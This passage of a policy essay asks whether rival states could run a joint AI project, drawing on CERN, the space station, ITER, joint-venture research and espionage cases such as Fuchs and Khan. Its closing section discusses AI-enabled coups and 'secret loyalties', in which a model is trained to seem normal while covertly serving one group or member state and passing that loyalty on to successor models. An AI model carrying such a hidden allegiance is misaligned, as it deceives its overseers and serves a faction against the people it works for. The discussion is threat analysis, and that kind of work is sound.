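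### CERN and Russia

CERN's founding convention, which came into force in 1954, excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results. CERN had no nuclear reactors of the kind that could help a country make a bomb. Seifert, in an essay he calls a patchwork of inferences, suggests that the American physicist Isidor Rabi and the US government backed the laboratory partly to bring West Germany into European science and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, CERN may have delayed the French bomb a little, but it did not prevent it.

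The Soviet Union and its allies set up a counterpart to CERN in 1956, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. Physicists from the two laboratories worked together for most of the Cold War. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and decided not to renew its cooperation agreements, which ended on 30 November 2024. This affected about 500 specialists with ties to Russia, according to RIA Novosti (2026). Russia's foreign ministry called the decision political and unacceptable, and the Russian Academy of Sciences has set up a programme to find jobs for physicists who return.

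CERN's members kept their agreement with Dubna, despite objections from Ukraine. Dubna is formally an international organisation with 15 member states, according to 360's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие*, but it is on Russian soil and Russia provides most of its money. European governments could therefore end their cooperation with Russia and still keep a channel to many of the same physicists. CERN has not broken with China, and in late November 2026 it renewed its memorandum with a group of 25 Chinese institutions that work on its detectors, accelerators and computing, according to China News Service (2026).

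### Mutual dependence or low military value?

Low military value isn't enough to save a project, because CERN's work with Russia had almost none and still ended. Two joint space projects also ended. In 2022 the European Space Agency called off the launch of a Mars rover months before it was due to leave on a Russian rocket with a Russian landing platform. The rover may now leave in 2028. In February 2022, German scientists also switched off their working X-ray telescope, eROSITA, because it was on a Russian satellite. That June, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, said he had ordered his staff to restart it without them. Leading Russian astronomers objected, and he lost his job the following month.

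The Mars mission also shows that partners can separate even when they depend on each other. Europe needed the Russian rocket and lander, and Russia would have shared in the science, but ending the partnership delayed the mission by years and endangered nobody. If the space station partners had separated as abruptly, they might have lost the station and put its crew at risk.

| Project | What a sudden break would have cost | Military value | What happened |
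|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to follow Apollo–Soyuz | Nothing already in use | Low | Lapsed by 1982 |
| Rescue satellites | Some coverage | Low | Continued |
| International Space Station | Possibly the station and its crew | Low | Continues to 2030 |
| ITER | Parts and years of delay | Low | Continues |
| European Mars rover | Years of delay | Low | Ended in 2022 |
| CERN's agreements with Russia | Staff and some equipment | Very low | Ended in 2024 |
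| Russian engines for American military launches | Launches for one side, income for the other | High | Sales ended in 2022 |
| NASA and China | Nothing already in use | High, in Congress's view | Barred since 2011 |

ITER and CERN are the closest comparison because both are civilian physics projects in Europe that faced Russia's war in Ukraine. CERN could do without most of its Russian equipment, and its member states could end cooperation by letting the agreements run out. ITER still needed Russian parts, and its members had no legal way to remove Russia. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes a European dilemma over relying on Russian expertise. The comparison suggests that dependence or legal rules mattered more than military value, but it can't show which of those two was responsible. A better test will come once Russia has delivered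 its last parts and Europe needs it less.

Only one case in the table combines dependence with high military value and a period of hostility, and it was a sale between companies rather than a joint project. Since around 2000, the United States had launched many of its military satellites on Atlas rockets with Russian RD-180 engines. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress told the Air Force to phase out the engines but allowed more purchases while American companies developed a replacement. When Russia stopped sales in March 2022, the last engines the United States needed were already in storage. Dependence kept the trade going for eight years, about as long as the United States took to prepare to do without it.

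An AI project modeled on the space station would have to give each side something the other needed to run the system and could not quickly replace. Splitting the keys to the model's weights would not do this by itself. If the partners quarrelled, the weights would stay locked, and each side could move its money and staff to a national model. Unlike a break on the station, this would not endanger a crew or bring down a spacecraft. Members would have a stronger reason to stay if their hospitals, companies and armed forces already relied on the joint system every day, though governments that fear being cut off would try hard to avoid such dependence.

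The cases also leave out projects that governments never started. Adversaries seem to have chosen low-value fields for joint work because nobody would let them share weapons technology, so the record contains no joint project between enemies in a field as sensitive as frontier AI.

### Effects outside the projects

The space station and ITER give little reason to expect that a joint AI project would make rivals behave better elsewhere, though such a benefit might still make the project worthwhile. Russia belonged to both when it annexed Crimea and when it invaded Ukraine. In July 2022, Russian cosmonauts posed on the station with the flags of the Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, and NASA rebuked them.

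The Russian organisations that worked with the West did not become less military. Roscosmos companies build Russia's intercontinental missiles as well as its spacecraft. Rosatom, which runs Russia's contribution to ITER, has become an important supplier of conventional military technology for the war in Ukraine, according to RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*. Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, argues that Europe is deceiving itself when it treats large-scale science as separate from politics.

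The 1985 Geneva statement endorsed both cooperation on fusion and the idea of a treaty on medium-range missiles. The two governments signed such a treaty in 1987, and it lasted until 2019. The claim in ITER's own history that, 40 years on, few of the statement's agreements besides fusion have been carried out is therefore a little unfair to the summit. But there is no sign that cooperation on fusion helped to bring the treaty about or to save it.

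The clearest exception came from bargaining over entry to the space station. Russia had agreed to sell India advanced rocket engines and the technology to make them, which Washington thought could help India build missiles. In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell the engines but withhold the technology. Two months later the two governments announced plans for a joint station, and NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million for work on the shared programme.

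The United States had won a concession from Russia before the partnership began, but its leverage weakened once the station was in orbit. In 2000 Congress sought another, barring NASA from making certain payments to Russia for the station unless the president found that Russia was working to prevent the transfer of missile and other weapons technology to Iran. By 2005 NASA was about to need Russian seats for its astronauts, so Congress granted an exemption to let it buy them.

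## What does research on joint ventures predict?

Companies have formed far more joint projects than governments have, and researchers have studied them for decades. Some looked at foreign investors whose host governments changed the terms, others counted how many joint ventures survive, and economists worked out how ownership affects partners' effort. Companies don't have to fear that a partner will use their joint venture to win a war, but they can struggle to keep a partner that no longer needs them.

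### Terms that change once the money is spent

Raymond Vernon, an American scholar of international business, called this difficulty the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), meaning a deal that turns against the investor once its money is sunk and its partner needs it less. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain how this happens in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). At first a foreign mining company can choose between several countries, or has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers it generous terms. Once the company has built its mine, it can't move it. Meanwhile local firms learn the business, and if the mine turns out to be very profitable, the old terms start to look like a bad deal to the government. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine.

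Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 30 a year for ten years, ignoring interest. The company needs at least 10 a year to recover the cost. The government would let it keep up to 30, because without the company there would be no mine. If they split the difference, the company receives 20 a year and each side gains 100 over the ten years.

After the mine opens, the company has already spent the 100 and would rather take a small payment than nothing. If the government could run the mine alone and earn 26 a year, the company's help adds only 4 a year. Splitting that 4 evenly gives the company 2 a year, or 20 in total, so it loses 80. A company that foresees this won't build the mine, even though the original terms would have suited both sides.

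The result changes if the investment is a factory that depends on a flow of new technology from the company. If the government could earn only 6 a year without that technology, the company's help is worth 24 a year.

| | Least the investor would accept per year | Most the government would pay per year | Even split | Investor's gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 10 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
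| After building a mine that the government can almost run alone | 0 | 4 | 2 | −80 |
| After building a factory that needs the investor's new technology | 0 | 24 | 12 | 20 |

The company can therefore build the factory even if it expects the government to reopen the deal. With these numbers, the company at least breaks even as long as the government could earn no more than 10 a year on its own.

Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, looked for this decay among 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that relative bargaining power shaped the terms, but that manufacturers' terms did not have the built-in tendency to worsen that was well documented in mining and oil. According to Eden and colleagues, he measured success by the foreign parent's ownership share, and investors in high-technology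 sectors kept their position best. Ownership is a rough measure, since a government can leave it unchanged and raise taxes instead.

Other studies they review agree on the main point. Vachani followed foreign companies in India from 1973 to 1985, while the government was nationalising foreign investments, and found that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept better terms in the long run. Bennett and Sharpe found that Mexico's government was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted access to its market. Once local suppliers depended on the carmakers, the companies gained power.

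Outside allies also help an investor. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and received nothing.

### Which member would be the investor?

A mine has one investor and one host, but each member of a joint AI project could be both at once. The United States, for example, would be the investor in a data centre in China that used American chips, and the host of a data centre in Texas that Chinese money helped to pay for. How quickly a member's position weakened would depend on what it had contributed.

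| Contribution | What the member cannot take back | What it can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Everything the project has spent | The next payment |
| Data | Everything it has handed over, because partners can copy it | Newer data |
| Chips in another member's data centre | The chips, if the host decides to keep them | Better chips, repairs and any licences the chips need to run |
| Researchers | Whatever they have taught their colleagues | Their future work |
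| A data centre on its own territory | Little, because it controls the site | Power and access |

Members that contributed only money or data would be in the mining company's position, as Iran was in Eurodif. They could protect themselves by paying in small instalments or supplying data as the project needed it, but a member would have nothing left to bargain with once its partners needed nothing more from it.

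Chip suppliers and members with good researchers would be closer to Kobrin's manufacturers. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a host that seized a data centre would soon need new chips. In a project between the United States and China, the Americans would have this advantage as well as most of the data centres. China's best protection would probably be its researchers, as long as the project kept needing new ideas from them. If the joint system became good enough at AI research to replace them, China would lose that protection and its position would become more like the mining company's.

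### How long joint ventures last

Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, studied 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States. About half had ended by their sixth year, according to Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury (2001), in *Joint venture instability*. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 11 per cent a year, and fewer than one venture in five would reach its fifteenth year. But the risk probably changes with age. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* found that the failure rate among ventures in the electronics industry rises to a peak in the middle years and then falls.

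Studies of larger groups of companies give similar figures. *Collaborating to compete* examined the cross-border alliances and acquisitions of the 150 largest companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Only half succeeded, and most alliances lasted about seven years. An article with the same title (1997) in the management journal *The Antidote* adds that 66 per cent of alliances ran into serious trouble within two years and nearly 80 per cent ended when one partner bought the venture. Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury cite a McKinsey survey that found almost the same lifespan and buy-out rate, so these figures probably come from the same research and should not count as separate evidence.

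Part of this turnover is ordinary business risk, because companies also sell and close subsidiaries they own outright. *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* compared joint ventures with wholly owned subsidiaries among 355 Japanese investments in American manufacturing. Even after allowing for other influences, Japanese companies ended their stakes in joint ventures more often. The difference came from sales rather than closures.

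A joint venture that ends has not necessarily failed. Yan and Zeng, in *International Joint Venture Instability* (1999), criticised earlier studies for defining instability unclearly and inconsistently and for leaving its relationship to performance vague. Inkpen and Beamish, in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (1997), use the term only for a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them did not plan and considers premature. By that definition, a sale that both partners expected from the start is not instability. Yan, in *Structural Stability and Reconfiguration of International Joint Ventures* (1998), argues that theories of why ventures are fragile do not explain why many last a long time.

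Kogut found that joint ventures end in dissolution and in buy-outs for different reasons. Buy-outs were more common in industries with few competitors and when the market grew unexpectedly, he wrote in Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*. *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), a later article based on the same ventures, confirmed that unexpected growth made a buy-out more likely and found that unexpectedly weak sales had no effect on dissolution. Kogut concluded that companies often use a joint venture as an option, making a small investment first and buying the rest if the market grows.

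A joint AI project would face both conditions. Only a few states and companies can build frontier models, and in the most alarming scenarios AI improves faster than anyone expected. Kogut's results suggest that a member would be most tempted to take sole control when the project was doing unusually well.

Partners were less likely to dissolve a venture if they had other business agreements with each other. Kogut compared this to an exchange of hostages, because a quarrel over the venture would put the other deals at risk. The partners in the International Space Station had such ties within the project. The United States and China could link a joint AI project to outside interests, such as trade in critical minerals or access to each other's markets, although they have often used trade as a weapon in their disputes.

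*When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* found that joint ventures were significantly less likely to survive if the partners also competed outside them. The French food company Danone and the Chinese drinks company Wahaha formed an alliance in 1996 that made Wahaha China's leading seller of bottled water. By 2007 Wahaha was blaming Danone for setting up rival ventures with other local companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Manage Alliances Better Than One at a Time*. Danone accused Wahaha's founder of selling the same drinks through companies outside the venture, and sold him its share in 2009. Secret national AI programmes could start a similar quarrel between governments.

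Adding more members may not make a joint project last longer. *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, which uses a sample of ventures by Spanish firms, argues that extra partners prolong a venture only if all the partners compete with one another, and shorten it if only some do. A project that joined the United States and China with several American allies would be a mixed group like this, though it is unclear how far an argument about companies' sales applies to military rivals.

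### Learning races

Inkpen and Beamish attribute many of these break-ups to what the partners learn. A foreign company typically brings technology, and a local partner brings knowledge of the market, the officials and the suppliers. Each depends on the other at first. Once the foreign company understands the country well enough to manage alone, it no longer needs its partner. In this account the local partner's position weakens over time, whereas in Vernon's the foreign investor's did.

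Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury give several examples from India. The South Korean carmaker Daewoo decided to buy out its Indian partner, DCM, after an initially successful project. Unisys, an American computer company, sold its 40 per cent holding in a joint venture to its partner, Tata Sons, and set up its own subsidiary. They think Indian companies often overestimated their position, because the local knowledge they brought lost value as the foreign firms learned. Other problems contributed, including Indian partners' shortage of cash for expansion.

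*Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991), by the management scholar Gary Hamel, examined nine alliances in detail. Some partners joined mainly to acquire the other's skills, while others thought only about sharing costs. How much each learned depended on whether it meant to learn, how open its partner was, and how well it could absorb what it saw. A partner that learned faster gained bargaining power, so Hamel warned against judging an alliance by how long it lasted, since a long alliance might mean only that one side was still learning.

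Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances*, explained when partners would race to learn. They separated common benefits, which partners earn together and only while the alliance lasts, from private benefits, which one partner earns by using what it has learned in its separate business. Suppose one partner can learn everything it wants in two years and the other needs five. After two years, only the common benefits give the faster partner a reason to stay. If these are small, it leaves, and the slower partner has learned two-fifths of what it came for. Both partners foresee this, so they hurry to learn and hold back what they teach. When common benefits are large, neither has much reason to race.

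A joint AI laboratory would produce common benefits, such as new medicines and a lower risk of war, but each member could also use its methods in its own military and intelligence programmes, and those private benefits could be enormous. The theory therefore predicts an intense learning race unless members can use the results only inside the project, as in the plans for a single world facility. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, which gives each government its own copy, would have to keep all sides learning at the same speed.

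Kogut's advice to managers would discourage a leading state from joining. He wrote that managers should assume their technology will leak and decide at what price they would sell it. If it is "in a sense, priceless", they should not share it.

### Who decides what the contract left open?

Every contract leaves some questions unanswered. A treaty signed today could not list everything a model trained five years later might be able to do, or specify who could use each new ability. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), defined ownership of an asset as the right to make the decisions about it that the contract does not cover. Hart and John Moore developed the idea in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). An owner can refuse to let others use the asset, so it gets a larger share of whatever they later bargain over. Partners without ownership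 expect to lose part of the return on their work, so they put in less effort. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

An example shows why shared ownership with mutual vetoes does badly in this theory. Two members each decide how much effort, x, to put into a project, at a cost of x²/2. Each unit of effort adds 10 to the project's value if they work together. They can't write effort into the contract, so they bargain afterwards and split equally whatever cooperation adds to what each could get alone. If each can veto the other's use of the project, neither could get anything alone, so each gains only 5 of the 10 that each unit of its effort adds, and stops at x = 5.

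If the first member instead owns the project, it could get 6 from each unit of its own effort by working alone. It receives that 6 plus half of the remaining 4, or 8 per unit, and raises its effort to 8. The second member still gets nothing if cooperation fails, so it still receives 5 per unit and puts in 5.

| Who controls the project | First member's effort | Second member's effort | Total value after costs |
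|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a veto | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| The first member alone | 8 | 5 | 85.5 |
| Best possible, if a contract could fix effort | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Moving from a single owner to mutual vetoes makes the former owner work less without making the other member work more. In an AI project, a leading state might send its second-best researchers because it knows its partner could block the use of whatever they build. On this reasoning, it would be better to let the leader own the project, as MacAskill's plan partly does by giving the United States a majority. But that would leave the rival unprotected, so a joint project between rivals would have to accept lower effort in exchange for that protection.

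Mutual vetoes look better when partners expect to work together for a long time. Maija Halonen showed in *Reputation and the Allocation of Ownership* (2002) that joint ownership can then be the best arrangement, because neither partner has anything to fall back on and each would therefore lose more by cheating. The space station's survival has a similar explanation, and both explanations fail if one member can build a substitute.

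Free riding would reduce effort even without a dispute over ownership. Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury model two firms that develop a product together and share the proceeds equally, but neither can check how hard the other is trying. One reason is that only the firm that sends the scientists knows how good they are. Suppose success is worth 0.4 in total, each firm's effort adds directly to the chance of success, and effort again costs half its square. Each firm receives only half the value of success, so it chooses an effort of 0.2, and the project has a 40 per cent chance of success. If each chose 0.4, the chance would be 80 per cent and both would be better off.

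In the same model, firms that race each other try harder, because a firm that succeeds alone takes the whole prize. With these numbers, each chooses an effort of about 0.29, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent. The firms still prefer the joint project, because a race duplicates work and leaves no profit if both succeed. Each firm's expected profit is 0.06 from the joint project and 0.04 from racing. If a joint AI laboratory worked like this, it would progress more slowly than competing laboratories. Governments worried about the speed of AI might welcome that, as long as nobody outside the joint laboratory overtook it.

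### Courts and buy-outs

These theories assume that someone enforces the written part of the deal. When companies fall out, a court or arbitrator can usually decide who owns what, and the loser normally has to pay. This is why Grossman and Hart could treat ownership as a legal right. Between rival states, whoever holds the machines and the readable weights makes the decisions the treaty doesn't cover, regardless of who the treaty names as owner. A host state that could seize the project would in effect be the owner in the table above.

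Companies can also agree in advance on how to separate. When the Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB and the American company Westinghouse set up a venture in power generation, the contract gave ABB the option to buy it and Westinghouse the option to sell. Either could end the partnership when the terms allowed, and Westinghouse would be paid. Most joint ventures seem to end in a sale like this. A joint AI project between rivals could not end this way, because a buy-out would give one of them sole control.

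Unlike a factory, an AI model can be copied, so a treaty could require the project to give every member the weights if it broke up. The treaty could instead require the project to destroy them. Giving everyone a copy would favour the member with the most compute, while destroying the weights would favour the member whose researchers could rebuild the model fastest. Members would probably know from the start whom each rule favoured, so the terms of separation could be as hard to negotiate as the project itself.

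The survival rates are a poor guide to how long such a treaty would last. They mostly come from companies in rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s, many of which expected to sell or buy out their partners eventually. Governments have kept some joint projects going much longer, including Euratom and Urenco, which have both lasted more than half a century. The research is more useful for identifying when a partnership is in danger: after one partner has learned what it joined to learn, when the partners compete elsewhere, and when the venture suddenly becomes much more valuable.

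## Whose side would the staff be on?

A company in a joint venture learns mostly through the people it sends there, and the same would be true of a state in a joint AI project. But the staff would also have to guard the project. They would work beside colleagues from a rival state, so they could notice if someone tried to copy the model or use it without permission, and they could refuse to help.

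Staff wouldn't need much loyalty to the project to notice and report cheating. A Chinese engineer who cared only about China would still tell Beijing that the Americans were copying the weights. Refusing to copy them would take far more loyalty, because the American engineers would have to disobey their own government. The sailors from seven countries who ran a destroyer together in the 1960s never faced that choice, but many United Nations officials did.

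### The international civil servant

Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the organisation's staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government". Member states promise in return not to try to influence them. New employees swear a similar oath.

The Soviet Union treated the oath as a formality. *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes how Moscow managed the roughly 800 Soviet citizens who worked for the UN and its agencies in the mid-1980s. The Soviet government nominated them, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them, and the UN took them on secondment, a fixed-term loan. The Soviet mission gave them instructions and assessed their work. They handed their UN salaries to the mission, which paid them 10 per cent more than a Soviet diplomat of the same rank would earn and kept the rest, about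 $20 million a year. About a quarter of the Soviet staff in the Secretariat were intelligence officers.

American intelligence agencies wrote that report, and they had an interest in making the Soviet presence look sinister. But Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN from 1973 until he defected in 1978, gave a similar account. Sciolino (1985) reported in *Spying at the U.N.* that he often went to the Soviet mission's morning briefings, where he received explicit instructions about his UN job. In his memoir he wrote that every Soviet citizen who took the UN oath had to commit perjury.

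Moscow did not take its officials' loyalty for granted either. In the early years it sent few people to the UN, partly because it feared defections. Later, KGB officers watched the Soviet staff, who had to report every contact with foreigners, including work meetings.

Other governments bent the rules less. West Germany and Japan broke a UN rule by topping up the pay of the officials they had lent. One Western ambassador told Sciolino it was perfectly natural for his country's nationals to report to him on what was going on. Brian Urquhart, a Briton who had worked at the UN for 39 years, thought the international service still worked to a surprisingly large extent, even if not everyone lived up to it.

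Vladimir Yakimetz's case showed what could happen to a UN official who broke with his government. Yakimetz was a Soviet translator, and later a programme officer, whose contract ran until 26 December 1983. On 8 February 1983 his superior told him of plans to request an extension. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet posts the day after. The UN let his contract lapse, although a General Assembly resolution promised staff with five years' good service "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent job. According to the United Nations (1987), an aide to the Secretary-General told The New York Times that an extension needed Soviet consent and that Moscow had refused.

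The UN's Administrative Tribunal upheld the decision. In May 1987 the International Court of Justice found, by 11 votes to 3, that the tribunal had made no error of law concerning the Charter. It saw no evidence that any government had broken its promise under Article 100. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987), the American judge pointed out that the UN had barred Yakimetz from its buildings for the rest of his contract, and took this as a sign that it was not considering him for a career there. He thought a change of nationality did not make an official less suitable, and might even show that the official was trying to escape a government's instructions. The Soviet judge voted with the majority, but so did the judges from Italy and Japan.

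Schwebel also quoted the British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice, who had argued before the same court in 1949 that an organisation cannot ask people to be faithful to it alone, even against their own state, and then leave them dependent on that state for protection. A joint AI project that wanted its engineers to refuse improper orders would therefore have to employ them directly rather than borrow them, give them careers and pensions, and find them somewhere to live if they fell out with their government. It still could not protect their relatives at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and an American engineer with a security clearance would owe duties to Washington that the project could not cancel.

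### Staff who served someone else

Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working on the atomic bomb for Britain and the United States. A German communist, he had fled to Britain in 1933. Britain recruited him for its atomic programme in 1941, and he offered its secrets to the Soviet Union later that year. In 1943 he went to the United States with the British scientists joining the Manhattan Project, where he developed many of the equations and designs for the first bombs and passed details to a Soviet courier, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*.

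The Americans had largely relied on Britain to vet the scientists it sent. After the war MI5 looked into Fuchs again, including his communist past, and found nothing incriminating. He was exposed by American codebreakers rather than his colleagues. They deciphered Soviet messages about his meetings, and by 1949 investigators knew who he was. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, according to the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020). He had not spied for money. He said the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb, and Dick White, later the head of MI5, described him as a scientist angry that Britain and America were withholding vital information from an ally.

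Other British scientists took home what they had learned at Los Alamos without breaking any law. After Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, Britain used their knowledge to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

A. Q. Khan, who took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, came from none of its three member states. From 1972 he worked for FDO, a Dutch contractor. *Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of posts about him, summarises a British government file on the case. The three governments had to approve any outsider who worked on the project, but nobody asked them about Khan. He was cleared only for "restricted" documents, but after a misunderstanding he received secret ones and spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took documents home and asked staff to photograph drawings for him. The file contains no sign that he had planned this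 from the start, and India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind.

Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's at FDO, raised the alarm about him. The SP, a Dutch political party, says in *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) that the authorities arrested Veerman, questioned him for three days and told him to keep quiet. Its account relies on Veerman's own words. Khan lost access to the centrifuge work in 1975 and went back to Pakistan.

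The Dutch government was slow to tell its partners. Urenco's joint committee met in autumn 1979 without a Dutch report on the affair (Hansard, 1979). In January 1980 an MP asked why Britain had heard about the breach only four years after the Dutch did (Hansard, 1980). Prime Minister Thatcher answered that she had now received the report in confidence and could not discuss its findings.

The version the Dutch parliament saw in 1980 said investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive. But the secret 1979 version concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. A Dutch radio programme revealed this conclusion in January 2005, ahead of the report's release that December. By then, inspectors had found a large enrichment programme in Iran that used Urenco's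 designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

In Iraq, a member state used a joint body's staff for its own ends. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, with help from more than 40 governments. The United States supplied eavesdropping equipment to help it find what Iraq was hiding. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that for nearly three years the Americans intermittently listened to the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, and the American government confirmed it.

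In a separate operation, American technicians who installed and ran the inspectors' remote monitoring equipment hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. They did so without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes outside its mandate, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, which drew on a Washington Post investigation. American officials declined to comment on the details, but a White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

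UN officials also suspected Iraqis assigned to the UN of telling Baghdad where the inspectors were going, according to a press report reproduced by the Global Policy Forum. The American side did more damage. Press reports claimed that the intelligence had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, and Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq did not let the inspectors back in after the strikes. When the Security Council created a new inspection body a year later, it required the staff to be international civil servants bound by Article 100.

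| Who | Official role | Whom they served | When the partners found out | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British scientist on the Manhattan Project | The Soviet Union | After about eight years | Deciphered Soviet messages |
| A. Q. Khan | Employee of a Urenco contractor | Pakistan | About four years after he lost access | A Dutch inquiry and German television |
| American technicians | Support staff for UNSCOM | The United States | Up to three years after the eavesdropping began | American newspapers |

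No foreign colleague alerted the partners in time in any of these cases. Veerman came closest, but he could report only to the company and the government that had made the mistake. A joint AI project could let any employee report directly to every member government, a rule that would have let Veerman warn the British and the Germans. The record probably understates how well mixed staffing works, because it omits thefts that people judged too risky to attempt.

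### Bias without betrayal

Most staff will never face a choice like Fuchs's, but they may still favour their own country in routine decisions. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker 2010) compared lending to developing countries with and without a seat on the Bank's board. Countries on the board could expect more than twice as much money from the Bank's main lending arm, an average of $60 million extra, and the gap grew when many countries wanted loans. The advantage seemed to come more from informal habits in the boardroom than from votes. The study found no significant effect in the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, perhaps because that fund allocates most of its money by formula.

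World Bank directors openly represent governments, so the study measures the value of a seat rather than anyone's loyalty. European commissioners, however, promise to be independent of their governments. *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) found that a country's share of the whole EU budget rose by an average of one percentage point, or about €850 million a year, when its national was agriculture commissioner.

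Surveys of the European Commission's permanent officials are more mixed. Liesbet Hooghe's *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few via International Socialization* (2005) found, from surveys of senior officials in 1996 and 2002, that support for European over national authority was fairly high but owed more to their experiences at home than to their years in the Commission. In a 2008 survey of 1,901 Commission officials, some wanted the Commission to lead Europe, others preferred national governments, and many fell in between. Officials can easily express loyalty in a survey, so these results are weaker evidence than the budget figures.

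If Hooghe is right, an AI project should not expect national officials to become loyal staff through years of working together. It should choose its own people rather than let governments choose them, as the Soviet system did. It could also limit small favours by dividing computing time by formula, as the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries does with its money.

### Witnesses and leaks

A colleague from a rival state can witness an abuse, but can also leak a secret. A project might get more of the benefit than of the harm by having several rival engineers work near the weights while limiting how many people know the full training method. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that nobody could copy the weights without working near four engineers from a rival member, and that each of them independently has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at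 least one would report it is 94 per cent. Suppose also that each person who knows the full training method has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of passing it to someone outside. The chance of a leak within a year is 87 per cent if 200 people know the method and 18 per cent if 20 do.

This suggests posting engineers from each side at the few places where someone could copy or alter the model, while telling fewer people how the whole training process works. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide the staff of their single facility into compartments for similar reasons. But compartments also make it harder for staff to judge what their work is for, so they may not recognise an abuse. The engineers' chances of noticing one may not be independent either, since a host government could send all its foreign staff home on the same day, though doing so would clearly warn its partners.

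Leaks between rival states may be partly the purpose of a joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib compare their joint laboratory to Silicon Valley, where engineers from competing companies swap ideas at parties. Companies try to prevent this, but between states that need to advance together "leaks are a feature". If American researchers know what their Chinese colleagues know, neither government can easily build up a secret lead. This argument covers only leaks between members. Khan's leak went to a country outside the partnership, and a dangerous AI model that leaked the same way would be a safety problem for every member.

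A leak between rivals reassures only those who know about it. Fuchs's spying helped shorten the American nuclear monopoly, roughly as a shared project would have done. But American officials did not know about it, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August. The spying had changed the balance of power while leaving one side mistaken about it, and Fearon thought this kind of disagreement over facts could lead states to war. If scientists exchanged the same information openly, both governments could plan with the same expectations.

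### When models do the research

All of this assumes that people do the work and can see what their colleagues are doing. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these estimates, so the figure is uncertain. If the share keeps growing, a foreign engineer in a joint laboratory would see less of the work and more of the models' summaries of it.

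Staff would also have less power to refuse if models wrote the code and ran the training. A government that wanted to misuse a joint system today would need many engineers, any of whom might object or tell others. With models doing that work, a few people might be enough. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises this concern about national politics. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems could replace many of them. The paper also warns about secret loyalties, in which an insider trains a model to behave normally while serving one person or group. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to successors it helps to build.

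In a joint project, the model could secretly serve a member state. It would then resemble a Soviet official at the UN who had sworn the oath, but there would be no morning briefings or salary payments to reveal the arrangement.

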